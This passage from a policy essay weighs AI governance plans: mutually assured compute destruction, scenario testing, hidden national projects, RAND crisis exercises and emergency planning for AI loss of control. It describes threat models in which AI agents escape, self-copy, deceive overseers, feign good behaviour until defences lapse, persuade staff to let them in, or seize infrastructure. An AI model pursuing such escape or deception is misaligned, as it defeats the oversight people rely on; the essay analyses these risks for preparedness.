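The fourth principle has to solve a problem that the first three create. Companies keep building data centres while the deal holds, so if it collapsed, they could restart the race with far more compute than they had in 2029.

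Tom Davidson calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives a range of 3.5 to 8 instead of five. Applied to the whole period, that range implies between two hours and two and a half days in 2040.

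Plan A's solution is mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each superpower destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Kokotajlo suggests using two methods together. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. The countries would also build their new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the rival's troops approached, the owner would destroy its own chips to prevent their capture. The economic damage would be enormous, but neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's territory. Plan A would give each country the means to sabotage its rival in advance, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would leave each country to find its own.

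The threat works only if a country can detect cheating quickly, can destroy the compute before the cheat has finished, and is willing to do so. Davidson worries most about willingness. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching nuclear weapons, but here it would discourage them from destroying a cheating rival's data centres. China would have a further reason to hold back. Under the plan, it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except their protected reserves. To stop a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

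The threat could fade as China comes to rely on AI. Suppose China rates a catastrophe from American superintelligence at −100 and losing its own data centres at −10. It should destroy America's data centres if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Once AI does most of the country's work, losing its own data centres might rate −60, and China should then tolerate any risk up to 60%.

Kokotajlo accepts that countries might let a moderately risky project continue. He wants destruction to be expensive because governments would otherwise threaten it in every trade dispute, and he thinks the result would still be safer than today's race. Countries would handle smaller disagreements through ordinary diplomacy, such as tariffs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The MIRI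 draft has a procedure, but it gives an accused country five days to explain itself, and an intelligence explosion in 2040 could be over before then.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and let companies improve their algorithms slowly. He argues that governments could add compute later if they needed it, but would be very reluctant to destroy what they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute also lets companies use safer designs, including ones that need ten times as much compute. Neither approach is fully reversible, but Davidson's looks safer for a deal that might not last, because rebuilding compute takes years and redirecting existing chips takes almost no time.

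### Testing a policy by writing its story

The team calls its method scenario scrutiny. A planner describes in detail a plausible world in which a government adopts a policy, then traces events year by year. Because the planner has to decide who does what next, gaps that would be hidden in an abstract summary become obvious.

Armed forces have long done something similar. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, published the results of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Players found that the United States would probably run out of some long-range missiles in less than a week, a problem that a general promise to defend Taiwan does not reveal. Pandemic planners use the method too. In Clade X, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018, former officials played a president's advisers and had to decide whether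 to restrict travel and who should get scarce vaccines first.

Scenario scrutiny shows a weakness in the sensible-sounding policy of using the United States' lead over China to slow down while seeking an agreement. The AI Futures Project calls a version of this Plan C. In its story, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year in talks, which fail because the United States refuses to let China inspect American data centres. The leading American company pauses just before AI can fully automate its research. Its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the companies tell the president that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and still stay ahead. The race then resumes. The lead provides only a few months for safety work because the policy never settled who would be allowed to check American promises.

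The story identifies a decision that supporters of Plan C have to make. It doesn't prove that Plan C must fail, because the writers could have let the United States admit the inspectors, as it does in Plan A. This freedom to choose what happens also makes scenario scrutiny weak evidence when people apply it to their own ideas. In a 2002 American military exercise called Millennium Challenge, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do. A scenario is a better test if the planners can't overrule the opponent. Repeated runs also help, and the Taiwan game had 24 of them.

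Larsen wants other people to write competing scenarios, including one for a halt and one for an international project like the one Forethought proposes. The table compares the plans in *AI 2040*, using Hamamoto's collection of median estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the six researchers. "Time for safety work" is the period between the arrival of AI that automates coding and the arrival of AI that could seize control. The last column shows the range of odds that five team members gave for each plan happening.

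| Plan | What the United States does | Where the story goes wrong | Time for safety work | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China and opens AI research to the public | Regulators approve something dangerous, or the deal collapses | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, fight China | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the longer lead for safety | Sabotage escalates towards war | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
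| C, burn the lead | Slows down a little while staying ahead | Rivals catch up within months | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D, race | Lets companies go at nearly full speed | Companies lose control, or one leader gains total power | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S, shut it all down | Seeks a worldwide halt | The halt collapses within a decade or so | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

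Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His colleagues disagree sharply about some of the figures. Kokotajlo and Larsen put the chance of a takeover under Plan C at about 70%, and Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S, a halt, is much closer. The team is sympathetic to a halt and thinks it might turn out better, partly because it is simpler and regulators are less likely to make a fatal mistake. But if a halt collapsed, the race would restart with less alignment research done than under Plan A. Someone who expects a deal to last should prefer Plan S. Kokotajlo says he might switch to it if a halt proved more politically feasible and more stable.

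### Hidden projects and a deal that decays

A government could sign the deal and still run a secret AI project. AI 2040 considers a hypothetical case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimates how much electricity the project would need and how fast it could improve its AI.

Suppose a leading company with 20% of the world's AI compute could go through an intelligence explosion in a year. If ten times less compute makes the explosion six times slower, a hidden project with 1% would need about ten years, or between five and 15 across Larsen's range of estimates. Alexander likewise reports that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Published algorithms would shorten these times, and stolen model weights could shorten them far more. Larsen lists whether anyone can prevent such theft as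 an open question.

Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a small secret project could move much faster than that. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, OpenAI or Anthropic could do so in months with their huge data centres, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. Fear of hidden projects is therefore a poor argument for racing.

The AI Futures Project gives a hidden Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that China would not think it worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain from slowing the United States even if the secret project failed. The objection is fair, because a project with those odds can still be worth having as insurance, so China may still have a reason to cheat. But China would also have slowed its own public companies, and discovery of the project could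 end a deal that was helping China catch up.

The deal also has to last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties held for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last limits expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. If a deal made in 2029 had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years to 2040. At 10% a year, the chance would be 31%.

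Alexander's answer is to finish within a decade or two rather than wait for perfect certainty. This pressures regulators to approve each rise in the ceiling, and Kokotajlo worries most that they will approve something dangerous. He thinks slower progress and public evidence give regulators the best chance of judging correctly, and says that anyone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable should choose Plan S.

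### Whether the detail is misleading

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen after a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a break could come about.

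Plan A needs a willing president, Chinese agreement, working inspections, honest regulators and successful alignment research, among other things. If ten independent steps each had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 11%. According to 80,000 Hours, the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, slightly more than the 3–15% in the table. Lifland puts the chance of a great future at only 42% even if governments tried the plan.

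An unlikely plan can still be worth recommending. If a campaign made Plan A 10 percentage points more likely and Plan D 10 points less likely, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover would rise by 4.7 points, by Lifland's figures. A more serious danger is that readers will remember the dividend and the Mongolian data centres but overlook simpler outcomes that the scenario leaves out. For example, one reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies, since a president could use emergency powers to take them over.

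Criticism has already changed the team's advice. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the scenario treats a deal with China as a condition for serious regulation at home, and Kokotajlo now largely agrees. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, see whether China follows, and seek a deal if it doesn't. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he asked for much more transparency and for companies to cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to around 10%. Congress could require both without China's agreement. Lifland gives domestic regulation without a deal a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover, so it would be a start but a poor substitute for Plan A.

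## Preparing for AI emergencies before they happen

A government can plan for AI emergencies even if it rejects every kind of pause. For example, it can decide who would take charge if AI agents escaped and began to damage power stations. Plan A and the MIRI treaty, by contrast, require governments to slow AI down, and a waiting period requires a company to do so.

RAND, an American research organization that advises governments, has a programme on this subject. According to its *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's researchers have repeatedly found that the tools and plans for a crisis must be in place long before it starts.

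### Investments worth making either way

RAND looks for "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Suppose a city can spend $10 million on manual controls and offline backups for its water system. If they would prevent $12 million in damage from storms, faults and ordinary hackers, they are worth buying even if AI never threatens the water supply, so people who disagree about AI could still agree to buy them. Now suppose another $10 million would fund a team that only hunts rogue AI agents and would prevent $1 billion in damage in an AI emergency. The team is worth hiring only if the chance of an emergency is above 1%.

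Few of a city's investments are completely free of regret, because it could have spent the money on something else. Fist, Khan and colleagues use the more accurate term "low-regret" in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) makes a case for preparing that should appeal to governments focused on competition. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. If one country gains $1 trillion a year from AI but loses $400 billion to accidents, a slower rival that gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion has the larger net gain.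 The argument applies to accidents that a country can survive and learn from, so it has little bearing on a permanent loss of control.

### The robot insurgency exercise

RAND also runs two-hour crisis exercises in which most players act as the US president's senior security advisers. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total is now in the hundreds.

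*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, so nobody knew their goals.

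The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess could therefore push the United States towards war with the country whose help it needed most. The facts can be hard to establish quickly, as they were after the attack on Hugging Face.

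Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. The players also wanted several things they didn't have:

- a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, perhaps on loan from AI companies
- communications that would work if the attacker controlled ordinary networks
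- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China
- a response plan

In two of the runs, players argued about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Other scenarios produced different lists. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an American company claims to have built AGI just as China announces a $200 billion programme to do the same. Players mostly wanted a way to check such claims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on biological threats that led to proposals for better disease surveillance. Better surveillance is one of the clearest no-regret investments, because it would also detect natural outbreaks.

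The exercises avoid one weakness of AI 2040's scenario scrutiny, because the people who write the crisis don't choose the government's response. But the exercises are better at showing what a government lacks than at finding out what would work. Nobody tested whether the items on the players' list would have stopped the agents, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. RAND plans to give some future players the missing tools and see whether the tools help.

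An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic and found confusion about who was in charge. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before the government had fixed the problem.

### What a plan for loss of control needs

An emergency plan needs a trigger, so that officials don't spend the first hours arguing about whether there is an emergency. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. For AI, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Apollo Research found that people also disagree about what loss of control means. Some definitions include failures that already happen,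 while others cover only very advanced AI.

Deaths or financial damage would be easy to measure but would probably come too late to serve as warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that loss of control will be gradual at first and then sudden. Earlier signs could include models copying themselves without permission or deceiving their overseers.

Because early signs are ambiguous, a plan should have several levels of response. Suppose an emergency would cause $200 billion of damage that early action could prevent. Isolating one data centre for a day might cost $20 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above 0.01%. Shutting down most of a country's data centres might cost $20 billion, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three severity classes.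 He recommends circuit breakers that act without waiting for a person to decide for accidents, and measures that escalate in steps if an AI is actively working against people.

A plan should name the person with the authority to move from one level to the next, and a deputy, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can succeed within about a day. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years in humanitarian response, asks who declares an international emergency and who speaks to the public when false messages are widespread.

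The decision-maker also needs legal power over the equipment the AI is using. An order to one company, like the one Anthropic received in June, would not stop agents running on thousands of hijacked computers with different owners. An American law from the 1930s and 1940s lets the president close communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, a condition poorly suited to a rogue AI.

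Officials need working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and power companies, because a developer may be the only one who can recognize its own agents. They also need contacts abroad. Chatham House recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance, since leaders in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. Everyone involved should then rehearse the plan, ideally with some of the usual phone lines and networks switched off.

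### What governments have in place

No government appears to have published a plan that covers all of this. The table shows the nearest arrangements.

| Part of the plan | Nearest arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | China's four levels of severity for AI incidents | A threshold for loss of control |
| Decision-maker | Chair of the US Super Intelligence Force | Announced power to declare an emergency |
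| Legal authority | General emergency laws, as in China and Britain | Rules written for AI that spreads across many owners' computers |
| Contact with companies | Incident reporting duties; a US early-warning system under construction | Proven links that work during an attack |
| Contact with other states | The new US-China channel for AI incidents | Agreed joint action |
| Rehearsal | One-day exercise in Canada; US officials in RAND's exercises | Regular national drills |

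China has the most written provisions for AI emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September tell providers of generative AI how to prepare for incidents, detect them, respond and recover. China also has an emergency law, which it has used for disasters and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

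In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Trump said the task force would also consult critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

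Other governments have mostly discussed the problem. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the exercise described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In Britain, the head of MI5 has warned of autonomous AI that could evade human control, and the House of Lords Library cites his warning in a briefing for a January 2026 debate. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, called for the government to extend its crisis framework explicitly to AI. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) called for a European preparedness report, ideally within six months.

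Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI said it rehearses a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Much of this planning is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Congress could pass those laws quickly, as it did the Patriot Act, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. If only the companies have proposals ready, Congress may adopt them without much scrutiny, so legislators and independent groups should prepare their own.

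### What can wait for help from AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that some of the resulting problems will arrive before AI can help with them. Some people think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems but reject it for many others.

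Manual searches for new drugs can mostly wait if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, because extra searching now would help only the patients who need a drug before then.

Preparing for attempts by people to seize power can't wait until superintelligence is available to help. A president or company head could use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country. Whoever had seized power would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

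A third kind of problem has to be solved before it arises. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they reach superintelligence first. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future wealth and power to a 20% chance of having all of it, because the first 20% is worth far more to them than the last. But they have to make the deal before either country wins, because the winner would have no reason to share.

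The chance for a deal could shrink well before then. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as everything. A country with an 80% chance of winning everything would accept a guaranteed 64%, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. It could therefore offer its rival up to 36%. With a 99% chance of winning, it would offer at most 2%. Enforcement is the larger obstacle, since the winner could break its promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could make such promises binding, but that technology might arrive too late for a deal.

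Emergency planning also can't wait, because treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up those negotiations much.

### Resilience and slow institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse prepare for a few years of extremely rapid change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore study how to make trials faster. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they also criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

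The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives earlier evidence for this view. Fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI slowly, often for good reason. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

The weakness of this argument is that attackers don't need to wait for institutions. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone deciding to adopt them. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI and some of its risks, but not cyberattacks, and they may delay defences against them. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by saying institutions need serious reform.

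The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can improve resilience without taking extraordinary powers over what companies release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Politics may explain some of the reluctance. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

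### Resilience against a more capable system

Resilience can help against a more capable attacker because some defences don't depend on outsmarting it. In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the power within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. Even a superintelligent hacker could not have used the network to stop them from doing that. Defenders could also use AI, and they would probably have far more computing power than an AI that had just escaped. Even a defence that eventually failed might give people time to find the escaped AI and shut it down.

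One objection to emergency planning is that a superintelligence would not attack where its defenders were ready. It could behave well until people had replaced manual switches with automated ones, or persuade an employee to let it in. It could also return as soon as engineers restored a system from backups. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Defenders also could not be sure of their own AI, which might side with the attacker.

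Resilience helps less the further ahead the attacker is. Suppose an AI must get past five independent barriers to cause a catastrophe. If it has a 50% chance of beating each one, it succeeds about 3% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 95% of the time. With ten barriers, the 59% would fall to 35%, but the 95% would fall only to 90%. Extra barriers are worth adding against human criminals and the AI agents of the next few years, but they are a poor substitute for keeping control of a superintelligence.
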